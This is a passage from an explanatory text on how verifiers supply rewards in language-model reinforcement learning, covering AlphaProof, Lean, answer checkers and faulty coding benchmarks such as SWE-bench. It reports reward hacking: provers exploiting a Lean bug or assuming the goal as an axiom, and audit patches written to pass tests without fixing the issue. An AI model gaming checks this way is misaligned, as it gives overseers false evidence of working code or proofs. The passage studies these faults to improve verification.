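A chess game thus took about 3.7 seconds of TPU time, nearly all of it spent choosing moves. Applying the rules to the final position took almost no time. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, the fully trained chess program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

Self-play also kept AlphaZero's games at the right difficulty. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so wins and losses stayed roughly balanced at every level of skill, apart from the advantage of moving first. This holds the policy near the most informative pass rate, 0.5, without anyone having to select problems, though frequent draws between strong chess players weaken the effect. A beginner who played only champions would lose every game, and the results would carry no information. One side's win is also the other side's loss,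 so the two players can't both raise their scores by cooperating, and knowing who won is enough without an absolute definition of good play.

Few useful tasks have this structure. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) points out that a theorem has no opponent and that proving has no single starting position that leads to every other problem. The paper describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics, with the proof checker Lean in place of the rules of a game.

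### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013, and according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians have embraced it more widely than any other proof assistant. Its users have built a large shared library, Mathlib, whose definitions and theorems new proofs can use. A very short theorem and its proof look like this:

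```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions P and Q, if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The second line is the proof. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "list" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. Here the object is a function that takes a proof of P (called hp) and a proof of Q (called hq) and returns them in the opposite order.

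The *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that the function turns a proof of P ∧ Q into a proof of Q ∧ P. If the second line ended in ⟨hp, hq⟩, the kernel would reject it, because the first item must be a proof of Q and hp is a proof of P. A long proof requires many such comparisons, but each is mechanical and requires no understanding of the subject.

People rarely write these objects by hand. They use *tactics*, short commands that build the object step by step while Lean displays what remains to be proved. Two tactics, `intro P Q h` and `simp [h]`, also prove the theorem above. The kernel checks the finished object however it was built, so a faulty tactic normally can't get a false theorem accepted. Users can also export a proof and check it with an independent program, as de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean*.

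Finding a proof is much harder, because the next step can be almost anything. AlphaZero's chess network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, most of them illegal in any given position, whereas a tactic can be any text and can introduce an object that the problem never mentions. For example, to prove that some prime is larger than a given number n, a prover can write `let p := minFac (n ! + 1)`, which defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. (n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.) The hard part is thinking of n! + 1, and the rest of the proof is routine. If p were no larger than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and so it would divide 1, which is impossible.

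Lean checks proofs exactly, but a training system can't let each check run indefinitely. AlphaProof limits the time each tactic may take and the size of the numbers it may use. A valid proof that exceeds these limits counts as a failure, but the limits can't cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

### Where AlphaProof's problems came from

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. DeepMind trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib. Given the current state of a proof, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search like AlphaZero's then tries the suggestions in Lean.

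The main obstacle was a shortage of problems, because mathematicians have written far fewer in Lean than in ordinary language. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini used those 50 as examples to add reasoning to the other translations, which gave about 7,000 training examples.

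The translator then generated new translations of problems that experts had already translated. A low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the expert's, and DeepMind added those it proved equivalent to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. This check is automatic, but it works only for problems that already have an expert translation.

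The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements by translating each one many times. Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a panel of Lean experts judged 60% of the translations correct. The rate was 81% in algebra, 77% in number theory and 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On 50 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, the rate was 64%. These figures date from before July 2024, so newer models may well do better.

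A wrong translation does little damage in training, because it is still a precise mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Lean checks the attempt correctly even if the statement differs greatly from the original problem. A wrong answer key, by contrast, rewards wrong answers. AlphaProof chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove a statement in each attempt, so even false statements could supply training examples.

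### Reward and selection

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into subgoals, only the subgoal with the longest proof counts. For example, if the first tactic produces two subgoals, one needing three more tactics and the other five, the total is −1 − 5 = −6, instead of −9 for all the tactics. This encourages AlphaProof to split a problem into subgoals of similar difficulty.

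The network trains on these totals to estimate how much of a proof remains. It learns to suggest tactics more simply, by imitating those in verified proofs and disproofs. AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so its training is closer to rejection sampling than to GRPO, with a tree search to increase the number of successes. One in ten training examples came from the human-written proofs in Mathlib.

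The system also chose which problems to work on, giving priority to new ones and those it had solved on some recent attempts but not others. It gave lower priority to problems it always or never solved, and removed those it had disproved. After a failure, it increased the search budget for the next attempt at the same problem, up to a cap.

AlphaProof's main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the problems into Lean took about 100,000, or nearly two minutes of TPU time per Lean statement on average. AlphaZero didn't need this step because the rules of the game generated its problems. AlphaProof's problem supply took more compute than its main training run, even though DeepMind began with a million problems that people had already written.

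### Practice on variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem. Gemini writes variants of the target: simpler cases, generalizations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on the variants and the target together, using the same method as the main run.

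This method depends on a verifier that needs no answer key, because nobody knows in advance which variants are true. Lean can check any proof or disproof. Hubert and colleagues compared the method with search alone on 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and 189 Putnam problems, all translated by hand.

| Average computation per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
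|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the first row to the last, computation increases 360,000-fold and the share of Olympiad problems solved rises by 25 percentage points. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the number theory problems and 73% of the algebra problems, but only 20% of the combinatorics problems. Among Olympiad problems, the translator also did worst on combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good problems to practise on. Combinatorics problems may also be harder for this method.

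The 2024 Olympiad was a live test because DeepMind froze the system before the problems came out. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems, one of which took more than a day. Four of the five required an answer as well as a proof (such as "find all functions with this property"), so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third.

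AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of training on variants for each. They included the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants had solved. It solved neither combinatorics problem. Mathlib's geometry was too limited to state many Olympiad problems, so a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, as independent judges, gave each solution full marks. The contestants had only hours, not days, to solve the problems.

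### From specialized provers to general models

A year later, a specialized prover was no longer needed to reach that standard. OpenAI reports that a general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold. Developers kept building systems around Lean. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean, develops a proof and passes it to a separate checker. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), it has in some cases solved an open research problem with a complete, machine-verified proof in roughly 24 hours. Other systems, such as Numina-Lean-Agent, have general models like Claude, Gemini or GPT write the Lean code.

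In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. The solutions came from Astra, a general model it had not yet released. Quartz (2026) reported that the 249-page manuscript came with Lean proofs of all ten results. None of the proofs contained `sorry`, which marks an unfinished step in Lean.

A much larger release followed on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI estimated each result took about as much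 computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

About 45% of the manuscripts OpenAI released came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. OpenAI warned that results without such code might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The kernel catches a wrong sign in a step of a proof, which a tired human reader may miss. Three withdrawals in one day don't measure the error rate of the rest, because specialists need far longer than a day to read hundreds of papers.

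These releases used Lean to check finished results. Much less is public about its role in training. In AlphaProof, Lean's verdicts determined which attempts the network learned from. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, two openly available provers, also used reinforcement learning to produce Lean proofs, whereas DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning left proofs out. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used Lean to score any attempts when training the models behind the 2026 results. More than half of the October manuscripts have no Lean code, so the model can evidently write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Training for that skill would need another verifier, such as a model that judges proofs.

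Lean can also help train a general model that gives ordinary numerical answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a method for problems without an answer key, in which the model's most common answer counts as correct only if it is proved in Lean. Averaged over nine benchmarks, three models trained this way did about as well as when trained with the true answers, for example 35.40 against 35.56. But 15.5% of the answers the method accepted were wrong. Lean's kernel doesn't accept false proofs, so these errors probably come from translating the question and answer into Lean.

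### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its writer intended, because the intention exists only in ordinary language or in someone's head. A small mistake in translation can make a hard theorem trivial or a true one false.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) give an example of the first kind in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. A problem proposed for the 2011 Olympiad concerns an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that at least n finite words have a certain property. An early version in CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, expressed "minimal period" with this condition:

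```
∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N'
```

The CombiBench statement requires that the word W not repeat with any period N′ smaller than N. But N′ can be zero, and every word repeats with period zero because shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no word satisfies the condition. The theorem's assumptions are therefore contradictory, and a contradiction implies anything, so a prover can derive the theorem in a few steps without reasoning about words. It could prove just as easily that there are a million times n such words. Requiring N′ to be greater than zero repairs the statement, and CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected it.

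Lean's arithmetic can cause the opposite problem. Every operation in Lean must return a value, so dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. One problem in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems, is to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. This is true; for example, 2 is both 1² + 1 and 1² − 4·1 + 5. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so when b = 1, 1 − 4 becomes 0 and the result is 5 instead of 2. The result is also 5 when b is 2, 3 or 4, and it is larger for larger values of b. The second form therefore never equals 2, so the Lean statement is false and no prover, however good, can prove it.

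Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five widely used benchmarks. They wrote programs that flag suspicious patterns, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and ran them on 13 versions of the benchmarks containing about 10,000 problems in total. The programs produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, a computer could certify that the statement was unprovable or empty.

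Neither number is an error rate, because many of the versions overlap, so the same fault can appear several times, and many of the findings are only warnings. When a language model reviewed the warnings for ProverBench, one of the five benchmarks, it reduced 427 findings to 277 without losing any confirmed fault. The programs also look only for mechanical faults, so they can't detect that a translator has left out half of the question. This happened with a 1983 Olympiad problem whose Lean version requires a proof of the inequality but not the cases of equality.

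Finding that kind of omission takes judgment, and language models aren't yet reliable at it. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were right, so it can narrow down what an expert has to read but can't replace the expert. To measure how the faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 provably defective statements by hand. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, so the effects of the two kinds of fault can partly cancel out, leaving a plausible but unreliable total.

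A mistranslated formal statement has more serious consequences when Lean certifies a new result than when it scores practice problems. Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, solved the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 124, but only in a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the faulty translation until Aristotle found a trivial proof. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi wrote of OpenAI's August results that a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the result proved is the one announced, although these looked good so far. Someone still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

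The software around the kernel also has to be checked. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let a tactic called `apply?` report success although the theorem had never reached the kernel. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. A prover can also avoid the proof more simply, by assuming what it is supposed to show as an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. On the Lean Zulip (2026), the forum of Lean's users, one tester found Numina-Lean-Agent "rather eager to give up and use an axiom".

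A policy in training will repeat any such trick that earns a reward. AlphaProof therefore checked every finished proof in a separate run of the standard Lean program and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three commonly accepted axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend equally strict checks wherever Lean supplies the reward.

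## Numerical answers and program tests: checks that need a key

Checking most of the problems that developers train on requires a *key*, either a stored answer or a suite of program tests, because these problems come with neither the rules of a game nor a statement in Lean. Someone has to make the key, and any mistake in it becomes a mistake in the reward.

A key is a fixed cost that all the attempts at a problem share. If it costs K and serves n attempts, the earlier formula becomes

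cost of one correct, accepted example = (a + c + K/n) / p.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the R1-Zero run went through its questions 1.6 times, with 16 attempts at each question per pass, so each key was used for about 26 attempts on average. If a specialist had charged $50 to work out each answer, the keys would have added almost $2 to the cost of each attempt, which was otherwise about four cents. Exam and competition problems avoid most of this cost because their answers are already published.

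### From an attempt to a verdict

An answer checker extracts the final answer from an attempt, converts it to a standard form, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. For example, if the reference answer is 1/2 and an attempt ends with "The probability is 0.5," the checker extracts 0.5, converts it to 1/2, and marks the attempt correct.

To extract an answer such as "0.5", the program may have to search thousands of words. Even if the model is supposed to box its answer, the program needs a rule for attempts with no box, or with two. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

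The next step, normalization, removes characters that don't affect the mathematical meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and the full stop after "0.5". It also replaces different commands for the same symbol with a single command in LaTeX, the typesetting language models usually use for mathematics.

A checker that only compares text would reject 0.5 when the key is 1/2. A numerical test divides 1 by 2 and finds that the values are equal. Algebraic answers need a symbolic test, in which a computer algebra program subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the result to zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of 1/e² − 1/6 and (6 − e²)/(6e²), which are equal.

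A numerical test must allow for rounding, which can let wrong answers through. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, examined a checker that accepts any number within one part in 10,000 of the reference. It rejects 501 when the reference is 500, but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, because that answer is off by exactly one part in 10,000. In Xin's tests, the checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. A tolerance makes no sense for a problem that asks for a whole number.

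Xin also measured how often checkers reject correct answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning and ran them through four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, disagreed on half of the rewrites, and both rejected a correct fraction when a full stop followed it. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the library's default configuration, so most of those failures should be easy to fix. Real attempts don't contain these variants in the same proportions, so the percentages can't be used as error rates for training. But because results vary this much between configurations and few papers describe the one they used, scores from two papers on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

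### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained

Even a fallible check of this kind can support a lot of learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers to each problem was counted. Both results were well above the human competitors' average. The model also did well on programming contests and on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

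The model's attempts also became steadily longer, and it more often went back over a step or tried another approach. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, so part of the gain came from the higher limit.

The reward depended only on the answer and the tags around the reasoning, so the text was often hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained on a few thousand readable examples. It then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. It later collected about 600,000 reasoning examples by sampling from the partly trained model and keeping only correct attempts. When fixed rules couldn't check an answer, another DeepSeek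 model compared it with the reference answer.

The AIME is close to ideal for an answer checker. As Plesner and colleagues point out, every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, so the checker has few formats to handle and a blind guess has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

### How often answer checkers err

A checker's *precision* is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of correct attempts that it accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues measured both for three rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, collected model answers, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the reference. Its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels. The table gives the recall on one strong reasoning model's answers for these four sets and a fifth collection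 that covers subjects such as physics and finance.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science (WebInstruct-Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The checkers' precision was at least 0.99 on every mathematics set, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly right. Their recall averaged between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the checker, which means they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. In general science, they rejected about half or more of the correct answers.

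The rejected answers were often correct but written differently from the key. In one case the key had π/4 and the model had written 45°. In another, the key had the binomial coefficient for choosing 4 objects from n, and the model had written n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. Units cause similar trouble, since a program that only compares text can't match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) identifies natural language in the answer or the key as the main cause of wrong rejections. In its audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, 38.5% were correct.

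Answers with several parts are even harder to check. In one example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the reference lists ten whole numbers and the model gives the same ten in two boxes, −2 to 2 and 10 to 14. Two rule-based checkers rejected this answer and a third accepted it.

Low recall raises the cost of each correct example, just as a low pass rate does. A correct example that costs 8.4 cents with a perfect checker costs about 18 cents with a recall of 0.47, because more than half of the correct attempts fail the check. The wrongly rejected attempts are mainly those with unusual answers, which is worse than losing attempts at random, and GRPO also gives each of them a negative weight. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. A checker that was adequate at the start of a training run may therefore reject more correct attempts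 as the policy improves.

One remedy is to have a language model recheck the answers that the rules reject. On Skywork-OR1, a small model trained for this purpose raised the recall of the Hugging Face checker from 0.88 to 0.98 and lowered its precision by only about a point. The second check takes more compute, and in one of Huang and colleagues' runs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model for it added 25.7% to the training time. A policy can also learn to exploit some of these models, which is hard to do with fixed rules.

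A checker cannot correct errors in its key. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, were wrong, and that 62% of a sample of database-query problems had wrong annotations. Such errors are hard to notice during training because a correct attempt that disagrees with the key looks the same as a wrong one.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

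An answer check rewards faulty reasoning as well as lucky guesses, provided the final answer is correct. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Two mistakes in a long calculation can also cancel out.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training still favours sound reasoning on average. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. The pass rate is then

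p = sα + (1 − s)β.

As long as α is greater than β, GRPO gives sound attempts a positive weight on average and unsound ones a negative weight. For example, if s = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the pass rate is 0.55 and the average weights are +0.70 and −0.70.

The argument is correct but weakest on hard problems. Suppose only 1% of attempts are sound and 5% of the unsound ones reach the right answer anyway. The pass rate is then about 5.9%, and only 15% of the passing attempts are sound. Sound attempts still get a large average weight of +3.6, but unsound ones average −0.04, so training barely discourages them. Rejection sampling would do worse because it trains on the passing attempts, 85% of which are unsound.

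In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied mathematics problems that models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters initially solved less than 10% of the time but answered correctly at least once during training. About half of the problems they could classify were still below 10% at the end. The correct answers to these problems often followed incoherent or mistaken steps. Putting more correct attempts into each batch didn't help, nor did loosening the limits on how far the policy could move. The researchers think the cause is how the model represents these problems, because what it learned from other problems didn't carry over to them.

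Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in reasoning. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained a model on questions that combine text and images, and measured how often its answers were correct and how often they were both correct and supported by its reasoning. Training on an answer check raised the first rate but left the second unchanged at 47.4%, because correct answers that the reasoning didn't support became much more common. A reward that also ranked correct attempts against one another raised the second rate to 54.7%.

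Whether this happens depends on the task. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), the model produced exactly the right sequence of activities within 256 attempts on about 14% of scheduling problems before training and 64% after. On another task, finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, rewarding only the answer soon led the model to drop its reasoning and write just a short answer. It remained poor at producing the subsequence itself.

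### A wrong program that passes its tests

Program tests check what a program does, so the format of the solution matters much less. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. But tests cover only a few of the possible inputs.

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and an attempt contains this program:

```python
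def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The test suite checks for "false" on 2023 and "true" on 2024 and 2000. The program passes all three tests and gets the full reward, but it incorrectly returns "true" for 1900. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

The program is wrong for three years in every 400. Three test years chosen at random would catch the error only about 2% of the time. With 240 random years, the chance rises to 84%. A single test for 1900 would catch it every time, but whoever writes that test has to think of the exception first.

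Plesner and colleagues trained on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with exactly three tests each, and they note that passing a finite test suite doesn't establish that a program is correct on every input. HumanEval originally had only a handful of tests per problem. When researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, measured pass@k fell by as much as 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. The programs hadn't changed, so many wrong ones had been passing the original tests.

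Larger test suites can also have faults. The same survey describes a study in which MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. The extended suite had rejected the rest even though they were acceptable.

### How a repository becomes a training task

Larger programming tasks come from the history of real software. When someone reports a bug in an open-source project, the report (an *issue*) is usually public, and so is the change that later fixes it. The project's developers often add tests along with the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark SWE-bench turns this material into tasks:

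1. Take a project as it stood just before the fix.
2. Give the model the text of the issue and the code, but not the fix or the tests.
3. Apply the model's change, called a *patch*, to the code.
4. Run tests that failed before the real fix and passed after it, to see whether the patch solves the problem.
5. Run tests that passed both before and after the fix, to see whether the patch breaks anything else.

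A patch succeeds only if it passes every test. The real fix passes them all, which shows that a solution exists and that the tests accept at least one. Model developers build training tasks the same way, and the project's programmers have already done most of the work of making the key.

However, these programmers wrote their tests to confirm that one particular change worked, and they had no reason to make the tests accept every other reasonable solution. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many tests that rejected reasonable solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability.

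In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and had found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned. One test suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that gave the function another name failed immediately. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task didn't ask for. The real change behind one task had fixed three separate bugs, but the task described only one, so models that fixed only that bug failed the tests for the other two.

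The 59.4% applies only to those of the 500 tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests would be expected. But these tasks also decided how the leading models ranked, since the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the real fix or details of the wording for some tasks, so the models had seen those tasks in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

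OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some tests were too strict, others were too lenient, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading. By then, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

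### Wrong patches that the tests accept

OpenAI's first audit concerned correct patches that fail the tests, while *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined incorrect patches that pass. A language model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue, and the audit compared the behaviour of each passing patch with that of the real fix. For 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the real fix. When a stronger model wrote the patches, the share rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs.

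The comparison with the real fix was essential, because an earlier version of the audit had counted three more tasks until Rajan found that their supposedly wrong patches were the real fix. A difference in behaviour doesn't always mean an error either, since a bug can have more than one good solution. Counting only differences on cases described in the issue lowers the two rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The stronger model had also seen part of the real fix, which a policy in training wouldn't have seen. Without that information, 32.0% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently.

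These figures describe what the tests would let through if a model tried to get past them. In ordinary attempts, incorrect patches pass much less often. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. That is a minimum, because a patch counted only if it violated a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. Another audit, TestJack, wrote extra tests for each passing attempt and rejected 43.5% of those on DeepSWE. The two audits used different models and standards of proof, and the gap between their results illustrates how hard it is to define a correct program when the task description leaves details open.

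Repairs take a lot of skilled work. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, about 50 minutes for each of the 480. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $84 per task, or over $3 per attempt if the key served 26 attempts. Even after the repairs, Rajan found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

### Making test cases for known problems

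Developers can reduce this cost by using computing power to make the keys as well as the attempts. The simplest case is a problem that has known solutions but no public tests. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from the programming contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which don't publish their test cases. It had a model write programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones to expose programs that run too slowly. It then ran correct submissions on the candidate tests and discarded tests that produced wrong outputs. From the rest, it selected tests that caught errors in incorrect submissions.

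The model didn't have to supply the right outputs, because the contestants' programs had already determined them. The method therefore works only where people have already solved the problem. It is most useful where many have also failed, because their mistakes can be used to choose which tests to keep.

Model-written tests are unreliable without such a filter. When Rajan had a model write new tests to close the gaps in SWE-bench Verified tasks, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the real fix. Running each new test on both the real fix and the wrong patch removes the bad tests, but this again requires a correct solution.

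### Planting a bug in working code

SWE-smith, which John Yang, Lieret and colleagues released in 2025, makes sure that a correct solution is available by starting from it. It takes a project whose tests pass and breaks the code on purpose. Undoing the damage is then a known fix, and the project's existing tests become the key. The steps are:

1. Install the project and confirm that its tests pass.
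2. Plant a bug. A language model can rewrite a function badly, or a program can make a mechanical change, such as removing a condition.
3. Run the tests again and keep the bug only if at least one test now fails.
4. Have a language model write an issue that describes the problem as a user might.

One project can supply hundreds of tasks because nobody has to find a reported bug with a matching fix. SWE-smith produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, then used rejection sampling to collect 5,016 passing attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these attempts solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

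Rajan checked how many of the 5,016 deserved to pass. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the original code, 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the issue. A model judged most of these differences harmless, leaving 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes that had passed the tests. Other model reviewers put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person labelled the cases. The audit also found 15 cases in which the patch followed the written issue more closely than the original code did, because the model that wrote the issue had described a slightly different problem from the one the tests checked.

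Rajan found somewhat lower rates in two training sets built from real changes to software. The rate was 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 attempts in Open-SWE-Traces, whose current version Nvidia released in October 2026. One rewarded patch in Open-SWE-Traces was for a program that draws a random sample, but the patched program still returned the first items unshuffled on the example given in the issue. In two other tasks, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same change, so a patch that ignored the issue could earn the full reward. The three percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some sets were audited more thoroughly than others.

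Researchers are starting to build better tests. The repair procedure produced 290 tests for 324 wrong fixes that Rajan eventually confirmed in SWE-smith's data, and each test accepts the original code and rejects the wrong fix. Arctic-SWE, a 2026 project that Rajan cites, strengthened the tests in R2E-Gym and two other training sets and reported better results from training on the improved sets.

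### Self-play with bugs

A policy outgrows a fixed collection of planted bugs. Self-play SWE-RL, which Yuxiang Wei, Sun and colleagues at Meta described in December 2025, lets the policy plant the bugs itself. As the injector, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, breaks the code, and removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the original code passes the tests and the broken code fails them. As the solver, the same model receives the broken code and has to make the missing tests pass again. These tests replace a written issue, so a faulty description can't mislead the solver.

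The solver earns a reward for passing the tests. The injector earns the most for bugs that the solver occasionally repairs, and is penalized for those that the solver always or never repairs. This keeps the tasks near the limit of the policy's ability, much as an equal opponent did for AlphaZero. Failed repairs also become new tasks, with the half-repaired code as the starting point.

This training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, more than training on human-written issues and tests did. Both benchmarks have the faults described above, but those faults affect the comparison between the two training methods less than they affect the absolute scores. People still supplied the ready-to-run projects. The tests also define what counts as a repair, so if they miss some of the original behaviour, the solver can pass without restoring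 it.

### Letting a program executor supply the answers

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't need existing projects, because the policy writes a short Python program and an input for it. A program executor (the software that runs the code) computes the output, which serves as the key. Producing the key takes only enough compute to run a few lines of code.

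Suppose the policy proposes a program that reverses a word and puts it in capitals, with the input "abc". The executor runs it and returns "CBA". The program, input and output can form three kinds of task:

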